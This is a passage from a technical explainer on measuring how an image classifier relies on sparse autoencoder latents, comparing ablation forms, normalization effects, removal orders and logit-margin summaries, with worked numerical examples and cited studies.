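Nonlinear late layers are the more common reason for a difference. Take a late neuron with a ReLU. If its input is 3 on the original activation and 1 on the reconstruction, an ablation that subtracts 2 lowers its output by 2 in the error-preserving form and by only 1 in the masked form. For a smooth margin and small vectors, the difference between the two drops is approximately

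$$e^{\top} H v$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. So the forms agree when the reconstruction error is small, when the ablation is small, or when the margin is nearly linear in the directions concerned.

A worse mistake than choosing the wrong form is to mix them, by comparing the original margin with the margin after a masked ablation. This difference has two parts:

$$m(x) - m(\hat{x} - v) = \big[m(x) - m(\hat{x})\big] + \big[m(\hat{x}) - m(\hat{x} - v)\big]$$

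Only the last bracket is the effect of removing latents. Sharma measures drops from the original image, but also runs the reconstruction with nothing removed, so readers can separate the two effects. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, reconstruction with every latent kept lowered classification accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Someone who measured from 68.25% would wrongly attribute this 3.4-point drop to the ablated latents.

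The error-preserving form uses the classifier's real prediction as its baseline, but $e$ may contain some of the evidence that the experimenter meant to remove. For example, an SAE might capture most of the direction for the hump of a 747 and leave the rest in the error, so the late layers would still receive part of it after every hump latent had been removed. The masked form prevents evidence from passing through $e$. When Lim and colleagues turned off all the latents, accuracy fell to 0.1%. But the masked form tests a modified classifier, which may rely on its latents more or less than the real one does. Running both forms only doubles the number of passes, and if the drops agree for an image, the choice of form doesn't matter for that image.

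### Checking the reconstruction

The usual measures of reconstruction quality compare $\hat{x}$ with $x$. Tiwari and colleagues report a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 between the two and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Both measures weight all directions equally, but the late layers may be very sensitive to some directions and unaffected by others. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026), for example, recover less of the variance in a language model's activations than standard ones, yet they preserve the model's predictive performance better when reconstructions are in place at several layers.

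A fidelity test should therefore run the late layers on the reconstruction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do this for language models and compute the absolute difference in loss on each input before averaging, so that inputs where the reconstruction helps can't cancel inputs where it hurts. They then bound the average loss of the original model, $R(M)$, by

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{loss} + \Delta\,\eta$$

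Here $R(h_G)$ is the loss of the model running on reconstructions from a pool $G$ of latents, $\epsilon_{loss}$ is the average absolute difference just described, $\eta$ is the probability that an input needs a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that one input can produce. In Llama 3 8B the bound was much tighter at later layers, where the reconstructions were closer and the remaining layers amplified errors less. In GPT-2 Small the choice of layer made much less difference, so using a late layer isn't a safe general rule.

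For a classifier, the natural equivalent is the absolute gap $|m(x) - m(\hat{x})|$ on each image and the share of images whose predicted class changes. If the gap is typically 2 and the ablation lowers the margin by 0.3, the masked form measures the ablation's effect on a prediction rather different from the original.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much the intervention changed the activation and the model's predictions. Ablating the latents ranked high on both of their lists removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average. It shifted the next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe and almost nothing for random ones. These small changes are some evidence against the idea that the answers flipped because the intervention had badly damaged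 the model.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, October 2026) shows how hard a result can be to interpret without a reconstruction baseline. The study used a version of DINOv2 with four register tokens, which are extra positions that correspond to no part of the image and give the network room for internal computation. The researchers trained one SAE on the register tokens alone. For each image, they set the SAE's five most active latents to zero and decoded the result. Because there was no target class, they measured the effect as the fall in cosine similarity between the network's later representation and the unaltered one.

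Removing the top-ranked latents reduced the similarity by 48.17%, while removing the five latents at the bottom of the activation ranking reduced it by 47.05%. With an SAE trained on all the tokens of the same model, the reductions were 7.86% and 7.39%. So the choice of latents made almost no difference to the result.

Varma and colleagues attribute the drop to the registers failing together once the damage passes a threshold. Replacing one register with its average lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing two lowered it by about 0.50. Their explanation is plausible, but the reconstruction alone may have caused the drop. SAEs trained only on special tokens such as registers produced reconstructions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original activations, and the comparison did not include a run that kept every latent. If such a run also lowered the similarity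 by about 47%, removing the top five latents would account for roughly one percentage point of the drop.

### Zero and mean ablation

Setting a latent to zero is only one way to remove it. Mean ablation replaces its activation with an average $\bar{z}_j$, so the vector that disappears is

$$v_{mean} = \sum_{j \in S} (z_j - \bar{z}_j)\, d_j$$

Zero ablation measures how the latent's whole contribution affects the margin, while mean ablation measures only the effect of its departure from the average. The two are nearly the same for a latent that is usually inactive, because $\bar{z}_j$ is close to zero. They differ more for latents that are active on most inputs. For example, if a latent for sky has an activation of 5 on this photograph and 5 on average, zero ablation sets it to 0 and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. If its activation here were 2, mean ablation would strengthen it to 5 instead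 of removing it.

The average also depends on which images it is taken over. In a discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one reader points out that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is named, and the reply agrees. For a classifier, the choice of images can decide the result. Suppose the hump latent has an activation of 12 on one photograph of a 747, an average of 11 over all photographs of 747s, and an average of 0.2 over the whole dataset. Mean ablation with the dataset average removes 11.8 of the 12, but with the class average it removes only 1, so a latent that might be the main evidence for the class appears to have very little effect. The average can also be computed separately for each token position, as Zhang (2026) does for a vision transformer in *Sparse but Not Simpler*.

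A third option is to choose the replacement value by optimisation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets a component to whichever constant gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. Any remaining increase in expected loss therefore can't come from a poor choice of constant.

The choice between zero and mean ablation affects how concentrated a computation seems to be. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) searched small language models for the fewest nodes that could still perform a task. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller sets than mean ablation at the same loss, so Drori used it for the rest of the project. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have described the models more faithfully.

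Zero ablation is a reasonable default here. Most SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so the late layers regularly receive activations without them. This makes zero a more natural value for a latent than for an ordinary neuron. Zero ablation also matches the definition of reliance, which concerns what happens when a feature is absent. Mean ablation can serve as a check on latents that are nearly always active.

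### One position or all positions

If the SAE reads many positions, the experimenter can remove a latent at one position (local removal) or all of them (global removal). Sharma does both, setting the latent to zero either at the grid position where it is most active or at all 49 positions.

When the network averages $P$ positions and applies an affine readout to the result, the two removals take these vectors out of the average:

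$$v_{local} = \frac{1}{P}\, z_{j,p}\, d_j, \qquad v_{global} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} z_{j,p}\, d_j$$

In the earlier example, the hump latent had an activation of 12 at two positions, and the sky latent had an activation of 1 at 40 positions. Local removal at one position takes out half of the hump latent's contribution but only a fortieth of the sky latent's. A small drop after local removal is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on a latent, because the latent may still be active elsewhere in the image.

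In a transformer, positions exchange information through attention. If the SAE sits halfway through the model, removing a latent at one patch leaves any copies that earlier layers have already written to other patches, and later layers can use those instead. Li removes each latent from every token when comparing SAEs. For an SAE on the class token after the last layer, removing the latent from that token is enough if the readout uses only that token, because copies elsewhere can no longer affect the prediction.

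Removing a latent locally can be useful for measuring how much the prediction depends on it in one region of the image, such as the nose of the aircraft. Global removal is the appropriate test of whether the classifier relies on the latent at all, and the ranking should combine the same positions that the ablation changes.

### Cumulative, re-ranked and greedy removal

Removing latents "iteratively" can mean several different things. The simplest version computes the activations and the ranking once, then works down the list:

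```
x = early(image)
z = encode(x)
a = decode(z)        # or a = x for the error-preserving form
base = margin(late(a))
order = active latents, highest score first

for k = 1 to K:
    j = order[k]
    a = a - z[j] * d[j]
    drop[k] = base - margin(late(a))
```

Cumulative removal subtracts the top-ranked latents from the activation one at a time. Removing ten latents this way leaves the same activation as removing all ten at once, apart from rounding, because the order of vector subtraction doesn't affect the result. Removing them one at a time only adds the earlier points on the ablation curve. For $K$ latents, the procedure takes one pass through the early layers and $K + 1$ through the late layers, and the late passes can run as a batch. Ranking the latents by gradient adds one backward pass.

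Removing more latents can flip fewer answers. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by the absolute size of their effects, so their list mixed latents that favoured "True" with latents that favoured "False". The share of flipped answers peaked at around 96 latents and then declined, as removing lower-ranked latents began to push answers the other way. An experimenter who tested only one large set could have missed the peak.

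The order can change only if the experimenter computes something again after each removal. One option is to encode the altered activation:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    z = encode(a)
    j = highest-scoring latent in z, not yet removed
    a = a - z[j] * d[j]
    drop[k] = base - margin(late(a))
```

Each round needs an extra call to the encoder, which takes little compute, and the number of passes through the late layers stays at $K + 1$ if the score is the activation. But this loop can remove latents that weren't in the original code. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents and has directions at right angles, matching encoder weights and no biases, and the activation is $5d_1 + 4d_2 + 3.9d_3$. The code contains latents 1 and 2, while $3.9d_3$ is part of the reconstruction error. After the error-preserving form removes latent 1, the activation is $4d_2 + 3.9d_3$, and encoding it again selects latents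 2 and 3. In the masked form, the altered activation is only $4d_2$, so latent 3 never becomes active, and the same loop can therefore remove different latents depending on the form used.

In any SAE, subtracting $z_j d_j$ changes the encoder's input to every latent whose encoder weights aren't orthogonal to $d_j$. Even the removed latent can become active again, so the loop has to keep a list of the latents already removed.

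A second option keeps the original code but recomputes the gradient:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    g = gradient of margin(late(a)) with respect to a
    j = latent not yet removed with the largest z[j] * (d[j] · g)
    a = a - z[j] * d[j]
    drop[k] = base - margin(late(a))
```

This takes $K + 1$ forward and $K$ backward passes through the late layers, since the forward pass that measures one drop can also be used to compute the gradient for the next choice. With an affine readout and a fixed rival, the gradient never changes, so the order is the same as before. The loop helps when the rival changes. If the first few removals put the 767 ahead of the 777, the next gradient is that of the margin over the 767, and latents that distinguish the 747 from the 767 rank higher.

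The greedy version doesn't use an estimate at all. In each round it tries every remaining latent and removes the one that lowers the margin most:

```
for k = 1 to K:
    for each active latent j not yet removed:
        trial[j] = margin(late(a - z[j] * d[j]))
    j = latent with the smallest trial[j]
    a = a - z[j] * d[j]
    drop[k] = base - trial[j]
```

With $A$ active latents, the number of forward passes through the late layers is

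$$1 + KA - \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Greedily choosing ten latents to remove from 64 active ones takes 596 passes, compared with 11 for cumulative removal. This is practical for one image but requires a lot of compute for thousands. Greedy selection can also miss latents that matter only in combination, because it considers one at a time.

A greedy search takes much less compute if its objective can be calculated without running the late layers. Li used a greedy search to find up to eight latents in one SAE that together reproduce a single latent in another. During the search, Li compared the latents' contributions at the SAE's own layer, and ran the late layers only to evaluate the finished set on different images.

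### What normalization does to the remaining latents

Many networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalization, which divides an activation by a measure of its own size:

$$\mathrm{LN}(a) = \gamma \odot \frac{a - \bar{a}}{s} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $a$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. If an ablation makes the activation smaller, $s$ falls and the layer scales up whatever is left. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that normalizing each latent's contribution separately is only an approximation, because the real layer normalizes all of them together.

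Suppose 25 latents contribute vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and each would add 1 to the margin without normalization. Removing nine of them lowers the unnormalized margin from 25 to 16, a fall of 36%. It also shortens the activation from 5 to 4, so the normalized margin falls from 25/5 = 5 to 16/4 = 4. That is a fall of 20%, little more than half the fall without normalization.

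The distortion can also go the other way, when a latent has a long contribution vector that favours no class in particular. Removing this latent shrinks $s$, which scales up everything else and widens the margin, so the latent looks like evidence for the rival even though it isn't. Batch normalization, which is common in convolutional classifiers, has neither effect at test time because it divides by constants stored during training.

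Drori found this amplification in the small language models. The activation entering the final normalization layer was smaller in the pruned models than in the originals, so the layer scaled it up more. This let a few nodes that each pushed weakly toward the correct answer have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scales at their values from the unpruned model, the search needed much larger sets of nodes to reach the same loss. But fixing the scales did not clearly make the sets more faithful. On one task, the nodes found this way generalised better to new prompts in the larger of two models and worse in the smaller.

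Zhang found the same problem in vision transformers. The study introduces IMPACT, an evaluation that compares ordinary and pruned versions of the image classifier DeiT-III. Part of the evaluation looks for a class circuit, the small set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decision about one class when every other node takes its average value. The circuits Zhang trained on the image labels depended heavily on amplification. With the normalization scales fixed at the full model's values, the circuits' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the original model, 19.2 in a model with 70% of its weights pruned, and 11.3 in one with 90% pruned.

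Fixing the scales exactly created a new problem. Average values sometimes made a token's activation vary far more than it did in the full model, and dividing that by the old, smaller scale made the numbers overflow. Nine class circuits collapsed to zero nodes during the search. Zhang's solution was a clamp, which replaces $s$ with

$$\max(s_{clean}, s)$$

where $s_{clean}$ is the scale in the full model on the same image. The clamp prevents the layer from scaling up what remains, but still lets it scale down an activation that has grown.

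Whether the clamp was used affected the study's conclusions. On 20 classes, the circuits of a model with 70% of its weights pruned were larger than the original model's by 0.77 percentage points of all nodes with the clamp, and smaller by 0.18 points without it. When 90% of the weights were pruned, the circuits were 0.29 points larger with the clamp and 2.32 points smaller without it. Only the 0.77-point increase was clearly different from zero, but a reader who saw only the unclamped results could easily have concluded that pruning simplifies the circuits.

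Ablating ten latents is a much milder intervention than Zhang's circuits, which keep about 15% of the nodes and replace all the others. The ablation by Tiwari and colleagues removed 5.7% of the activation's length, which can amplify the remainder by only about 6% at the next normalization layer. This amplification grows as more latents are removed, so it may partly explain why an ablation curve flattens after many removals.

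An experimenter who wants to know what the network would compute from the altered activation can run the ablation without the clamp. Clamping to $s_{clean}$, taken from the baseline run, gives a result closer to the definition of reliance, in which everything else stays unchanged. Plotting both curves shows how much of the difference from baseline comes from rescaling.

### Latents that enter and leave after an ablation

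After measuring a drop, an experimenter may want to trace the ablation's effects by applying another SAE to a later layer and looking for latents whose activations changed. TopK SAEs complicate this because the ablation can change which latents the later SAE selects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single latents to zero in small language models from the Pythia family and encoded the activation at the next layer. (The "margin" in this title is a latent's distance from the TopK cutoff, not the logit margin.) Across five pairs of public SAEs, 74% to 89% of these ablations changed which latents the next SAE selected.

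Very small changes can alter which latents are selected, because there is usually an unselected latent just below the cutoff. When it crosses the cutoff, its activation jumps from zero to about the cutoff value, and the latent it displaces drops to zero. Averaged over the ablations that changed the selection, these entering and leaving latents accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, some latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU latent's activation grows smoothly from zero.

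The usual way to predict these changes without rerunning the network is to use gradients and assume the same latents stay selected. Li instead predicted every latent's new score and applied the TopK rule again. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li also proves that the new prediction is exact if the layers in between are affine along the change. The advantage disappeared for large ablations. When Li removed all 16 active latents in that pair, the errors were 0.670 with TopK reapplied and 0.631 with the original selection.

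The new selection predicted the code better than the old one did, but it predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li inserted the predicted latents into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection, 0.146 with the old one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. The new selection did worse because swapping one latent for another changes the reconstruction a lot, even if the model's own activation has barely changed. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this effect, but Li's test kept the reconstruction error from before the ablation.

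None of this affects the margin drop, provided that the late layers run on the altered activation and no second SAE replaces anything further on. The experimenter can then encode later activations for inspection without changing the result. Newly active latents in those encodings may reflect the cutoff more than any real change in the network, so they are poor evidence of how the classifier compensated. There is also little reason to predict the changes, because rerunning the layers gives them exactly. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, recomputing 48 ablations took 2.93 milliseconds, while Li's prediction took 10.3.

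## Measuring the drop in the logit margin

After each removal, the late layers return one logit per class, and the experimenter has to reduce this list to a single number. For a target class $t$ and an activation $a$, the logit margin is

$$m(a) = f_t(a) - \max_{c \neq t} f_c(a)$$

The margin is positive if the classifier picks the target, zero if the target ties for first place, and negative if another class wins. If $a_0$ is the activation before ablation and $a_k$ is the activation without the top $k$ latents, the margin drop is

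$$D_k = m(a_0) - m(a_k)$$

In the masked-reconstruction form, $a_0$ is the reconstruction with every latent kept. Sharma reports drops for latents from this baseline, although the study's general formula starts from the original image. A reported drop should always come with its baseline and form of ablation, because small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shift such scores a lot, as *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found for language models.

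The experimenter also has to choose the target class before removing any latents and keep it the same along the whole curve. If the target switched to whichever class had the highest logit, the margin could never become negative. The true label and the original prediction are the same class on images the model classifies correctly. On the others, the true label starts with a negative margin, so the original prediction is the better target for testing what a prediction relies on.

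### Other measures of the same ablation

The simplest alternative is the target's logit alone, but it falls whenever an ablation lowers every logit, even if the decision is no less secure. In Sharma's results, setting latent 6392 (windows on airliners) to zero at all grid positions lowered the true class's logit by 0.074 on average, and doing the same to latent 2545 (landing gear on 737s) lowered it by 0.073. The margin fell by only 0.016 for the first latent but by 0.114 for the second, because the highest competing logit fell by 0.058 in the first case and rose by 0.041 in the second.

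Probability takes the other classes into account, but it saturates. With two classes, the target's probability depends only on the margin:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Lowering the margin by 2 reduces the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975 if the margin starts at 8, but from 0.88 to 0.50 if it starts at 2. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a token's logit has to rise by 9.22 to take its probability from 99% to 99.9999%. Log-probability is also insensitive near a probability of 1, and changes by only 0.01 in this example. Guo and colleagues measure effects in log-probability, which is less of a problem for an answer with a probability of 0.349, like "Turkish" in their example, than for a confident image classifier.

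Because probability saturates, it can rank two interventions in the opposite order from the margin. Sharma also blurred the image patch where each latent was most active. For latent 2545, the blur lowered the margin by 1.395 and the probability by 0.002. For latent 1420, which responds to parts of the wing, it lowered the margin by 0.669 and the probability by 0.051. The first blur therefore had about twice the effect on the margin but less than a twentieth of the effect on the probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found a similar disagreement in GPT-2 XL, where one token position looked more important when measured by probability than by the difference between two logits.

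Measuring probability also makes it hard to find latents that lower a rival class's logit. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that a component can push an answer's logit below average, but after softmax, a below-average answer and an average one may both have probabilities close to zero.

A better alternative is the log-odds of the target, $\ln\big(p_t/(1-p_t)\big)$, which *Forbidden Facts* describes as a natural measure for models that output logits. In terms of the logits, it equals

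$$f_t - \ln \sum_{c \neq t} e^{f_c}$$

The sum is between 1 and $C-1$ times its largest term, where $C$ is the number of classes, so the log-odds lie between $m - \ln(C-1)$ and $m$. They equal the margin when there are two classes and can be up to 4.2 lower with Sharma's 70 classes. They change smoothly when one rival overtakes another, but they combine the strongest rival with many weak ones, so a change is harder to attribute to a particular pair of classes.

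An ablation changes accuracy and the flip rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes) only when it pushes the margin across zero. When Sharma blurred a larger region around each latent's most active patch, the margin fell by 6.294 for latent 1420 and by 5.693 for latent 2545. Despite these similar drops, the predicted class changed in 54% of cases for latent 1420 and only 4% for latent 2545. The photographs of 737s used for latent 2545 presumably started with much larger margins.

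*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) also reports large drops in the logit margin with little change in accuracy, in language models with about a billion active parameters. The study ablated attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, by replacing their outputs with averages. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Ablating five heads in the model OLMoE cut the correct name's lead over the other name from 3.95 logits to 0.95, but the share of prompts on which the correct name was the model's top answer rose by 0.6 percentage points from 58.6%. In another task, the model completed a historical date range with a later year. Ablating five heads in the model OLMo lowered the average lead of valid years over invalid ones by 1.98 logits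 from about 5.0, while top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.6 points from 99.6%.

Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablations in these models. The results support reporting a logit difference alongside it, but neither of Xu's differences is quite the margin defined above. Before any ablation, OLMoE gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 99.6% of prompts, yet some third word or punctuation mark ranked first on about 41% of prompts. On those prompts, the margin was negative while the difference between the two names' logits was positive. An ablation that only raised the wrong name's logit could shrink that difference without changing the margin, which might partly explain why the top answers didn't change. The margin avoids this problem because it uses the maximum logit over all other classes.

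### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C, and an image has four active latents. The late layers are a linear readout, so each class's logit is the sum of the contributions in its column.

| Latent | Activation | Adds to A | Adds to B | Adds to C | Contribution to A's margin over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
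| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The classifier predicts A. The rival is B, and the margin is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. Removing the latents in order of activation gives this curve:

| Removed so far | Logits of A, B, C | Margin | Margin drop | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 4.5, 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 5, 1.5, 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.79 |
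| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.33 |

Removing latent 1 lowers all three logits by 3, so the margin stays at 3.5. Removing latent 2 lowers A's logit by 2 and leaves B's unchanged. Latent 3 is evidence for B, so removing it restores most of the lost margin. Someone who stopped after these three removals would measure a total drop of only 0.5 and might conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on a few latents.

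Ranking by contribution to the margin puts latent 4 first, even though it is the least active:

| Removed so far | Logits of A, B, C | Margin | Margin drop | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 4.5, 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 5, 4.5, 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 4, 2 | 3, 4.5, 3 | −1.5 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 0, 1.5, 0 | −1.5 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.33 |

Removing two latents is enough to change the prediction to B. Both curves end at the same point because the order of removal doesn't matter once all four latents are gone.

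### When the rival changes

Removing latent 3 alone raises the margin by only 0.5, even though the latent contributes −1.5 to A's margin over B. The removal lowers B's logit from 4.5 to 3, so C, with a logit of 4, becomes A's closest rival. The margin therefore rises from 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 to 8 − 4 = 4.

With an affine readout, this kind of surprise can only go one way. The drop is always at least as large as the sum of the removed latents' contributions, measured against the original rival. To prove this, write the target's lead over class $c$ as $g_c(a) = f_t(a) - f_c(a)$. The margin is the smallest of these leads. Removing a set $S$ of latents subtracts $v = \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$ from the activation, and so lowers the lead over class $c$ by exactly

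$$K_c(S) = \sum_{j \in S} z_j\,(w_t - w_c) \cdot d_j$$

Let $r$ be the rival before the ablation. The new margin can't exceed the new lead over $r$, because the margin is the smallest lead. Therefore

$$m(a_0 - v) \;\le\; g_r(a_0 - v) \;=\; g_r(a_0) - K_r(S) \;=\; m(a_0) - K_r(S)$$

and rearranging gives

$$m(a_0) - m(a_0 - v) \;\ge\; K_r(S)$$

The two sides are equal if $r$ is still the strongest rival after the ablation, or ties for that position.

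If a different class $s$ becomes the rival, the drop is

$$m(a_0) - m(a_0 - v) = K_s(S) - \big[g_s(a_0) - g_r(a_0)\big]$$

The bracket is how far $s$ was behind $r$ at the start, so it is never negative, and the drop is at most $K_s(S)$. Latent 3 contributes −1.5 against B and 0 against C, and C started 0.5 behind B, so the drop is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which matches the direct calculation. Removing latents 3 and 4 together also makes C the rival, but here the margin falls by 2.5, even though their contributions against B add up to only 1.5.

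The bound implies that the prediction must change if the removed contributions sum to more than the baseline margin, whatever the other classes' logits are. It also shows that the drops from removing latents individually don't sum to the drop from removing them together. For example, removing latent 3 raises the margin by 0.5 when the other latents are present, but by 1.5 after latents 1 and 2 are removed.

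An experimenter who wants effects that add up exactly can instead track the lead over the original rival class. This addresses only why the classifier preferred A to B. Plotting this lead next to the margin shows where the rival changed. If the late layers are nonlinear, the proof no longer holds, and the true drop can be larger or smaller than the sum of the contributions.

### Reducing the curve to a number

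The ablation curve resembles the older deletion curve, which researchers use to test heatmaps of the regions that matter to an image classifier. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) credits deletion and insertion curves to Petsiuk (2018). For a deletion curve, the experimenter removes regions from the image, starting with those the heatmap scores highest, and plots the fall in the classifier's confidence. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the regions back. Dreyer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CLIP, with latents in place of regions. A deletion curve evaluates the heatmap's ranking, and a faster fall means a better ranking. The ablation test uses the same kind of curve to learn about the classifier, so a slow fall could mean either that the classifier relies on many features or that the ranking missed the important ones.

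Several numbers can summarise a curve. For the worked example they are:

| Summary | Activation order | Contribution order |
|---|---|---|
| Latents removed before half the margin is gone | 2 | 1 |
| Latents removed before the prediction flips | Never flips | 2 |
| Share of the baseline margin lost after two removals | 57% | 143% |
| Average drop over all four removals | 1.5 | 4.125 |

The number of latents needed to lose half the margin directly measures concentration, but it records only the first crossing. When latents are removed in activation order, the margin falls below half after two removals and rises back above half after three. The number needed to flip the prediction has the clearest meaning, but it depends heavily on the initial margin. It is also only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would flip the prediction, since another order might flip it sooner. Heimersheim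 and Nanda (2024) similarly note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically don't claim that a set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour is the smallest possible.

*SALVE*'s suppression threshold is a continuous counterpart of the flip count. It requires the class's logit to be positive, as a sign that the classifier initially favours that class. In a softmax classifier, a class with a logit of 2 ranks below one with a logit of 5, so a threshold based on the margin would be safer. With an affine readout and a fixed rival, the margin reaches zero when the experimenter subtracts $m(a_0)/K_r$ times the latent's contribution. For latent 4 in the example, this ratio is 3.5/3 ≈ 1.17. Full ablation subtracts the contribution only once, so it doesn't quite change the prediction.

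The share of the baseline margin lost is $D_k / m(a_0)$. A value above 100% means the prediction has flipped. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a similar fraction of a logit difference for language models and argues that this fraction reflects the success of an intervention better than the share of flipped predictions does.

The average drop corresponds to the area over the margin curve. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, study the standard version for input features, which they attribute to Samek and colleagues (2016). Applied to the margin over $K$ removals, it is

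$$\bar{D}_K = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_k$$

The average drop uses the whole curve, but it depends on $K$, the total number of latents removed. Suppose three latents contribute 2 each to a margin of 6, and the others contribute nothing. If those three are removed first, the average drop is 4 for $K=3$ and 5.9 for $K=60$, although the classifier is the same. Rankings should therefore be compared at the same $K$.

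Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use areas under curves of a normalised logit difference. They keep a chosen share of a language model's components and ablate the rest, whereas the SAE test ablates the chosen ones, but the normalisation carries over. For latents, the share of the margin that remains would be

$$R_k = \frac{m(a_k) - m(a_{all})}{m(a_0) - m(a_{all})}$$

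where $a_{all}$ is the activation with every latent removed. The correction matters when the readout's constants or the decoder's bias already favour some class. If the margin is 5 at baseline and 2 with no latents at all, the latents account for a net 3, and losing 1.5 means losing half of what they supply.

Mueller and colleagues use two areas because some components work against the answer. The first is the area under the normalised curve, which is larger when a method finds components that help. The second is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, which counts departures from the full model's behaviour in either direction. Latents can also work against the answer. In the example, removing latent 3 first raises $R_k$ to 4/3.5 = 1.14, and this gain would partly cancel later losses in the area under the curve. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted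 Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) shows a real curve with such a rise, where masking redundant parts of an image and its caption raised their similarity above the original value.

Mueller and colleagues evaluate ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and compute the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule. Half of the area depends on only two sizes, 50% and 100%. An equivalent area over all active latents would give very little weight to the first few removals, which are the ones that matter to a claim about a few features.

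### A curve that turns back

The ablation by Tiwari and colleagues, in which the share of flipped answers peaked at around 96 latents, shows how much a single summary can hide. The average margin fell and recovered along with it:

| Latents removed | Average margin | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28 | 0% |
| 96 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 126 | 1.87 | 10% |

Removing 96 latents reduced the logit margin by 2.18, or 96%. Removing 30 more restored 1.77 of that loss. Testing only the full set of 126 would have shown a loss of 18%.

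Tiwari and colleagues define the model's margin as the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", regardless of which answer the model first gave. In their appendix, they label this curve a "probe margin" but discuss it as a measure of the model's confidence in its answers. They attribute the recovery to what they call sign-incoherence among the lowest-ranked latents, which pushed in the opposite direction from the top-ranked ones. Latent 3 has the same effect in the worked example.

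They also considered whether the model had stopped working. Its answers remained valid throughout, and the average absolute margin, which ignores the sign, stayed between 1.7 and 2.8. The average margin was therefore 0.10 because large positive margins on some statements nearly cancelled large negative margins on others, not because the model was undecided.

The explanation fits their ranking, which ignored the sign of each latent's effect. A change in the competing answer can't be responsible, because the margin compares the same two answers throughout. But the late layers are nonlinear, so ablating the last 30 latents might raise the margin only because the first 96 are already gone. Ablating those 30 on their own would distinguish the two explanations. The ranking also seems to have been a poor guide to the size of each latent's effect, because ablating the 30 latents at the bottom undid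 most of the effect of ablating the 96 above them.

The choice of target also affects this curve. In a separate test on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. For the 90, an ablation that favours "False" strengthens the original answer but lowers the margin as Tiwari and colleagues define it. Using each statement's original answer as the target would count those cases as negative drops.

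### Averaging over images

For a set of images, the experimenter usually averages the drop at each $k$. Averaging the share of margin lost can mislead, because dividing by a small baseline gives extreme values. If one image has a margin of 10 and loses 2, while another has a margin of 0.1 and loses 0.5, the shares are 20% and 500%, and their average is 260%. Dividing the total drop by the total margin gives 2.5/10.1, or about 25%, which describes the pair much better. The median share is another option for larger sets.

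For some images, the prediction never flips within the range tested, so the number of latents needed to flip it is unknown. Leaving those images out would make predictions seem to depend on fewer latents than they do. It is safer to plot, for each $k$, the share of all images whose prediction has flipped at or before that $k$.

Comparisons between two rankings should use the same images for both. Images differ greatly in how much margin they have to lose, and pairing removes most of this variation. Suppose the drops under each ranking have a standard deviation of 2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two rankings. With 200 images, the standard error of the difference in average drop is

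$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 2^2 - 2(0.9)(2)(2)}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

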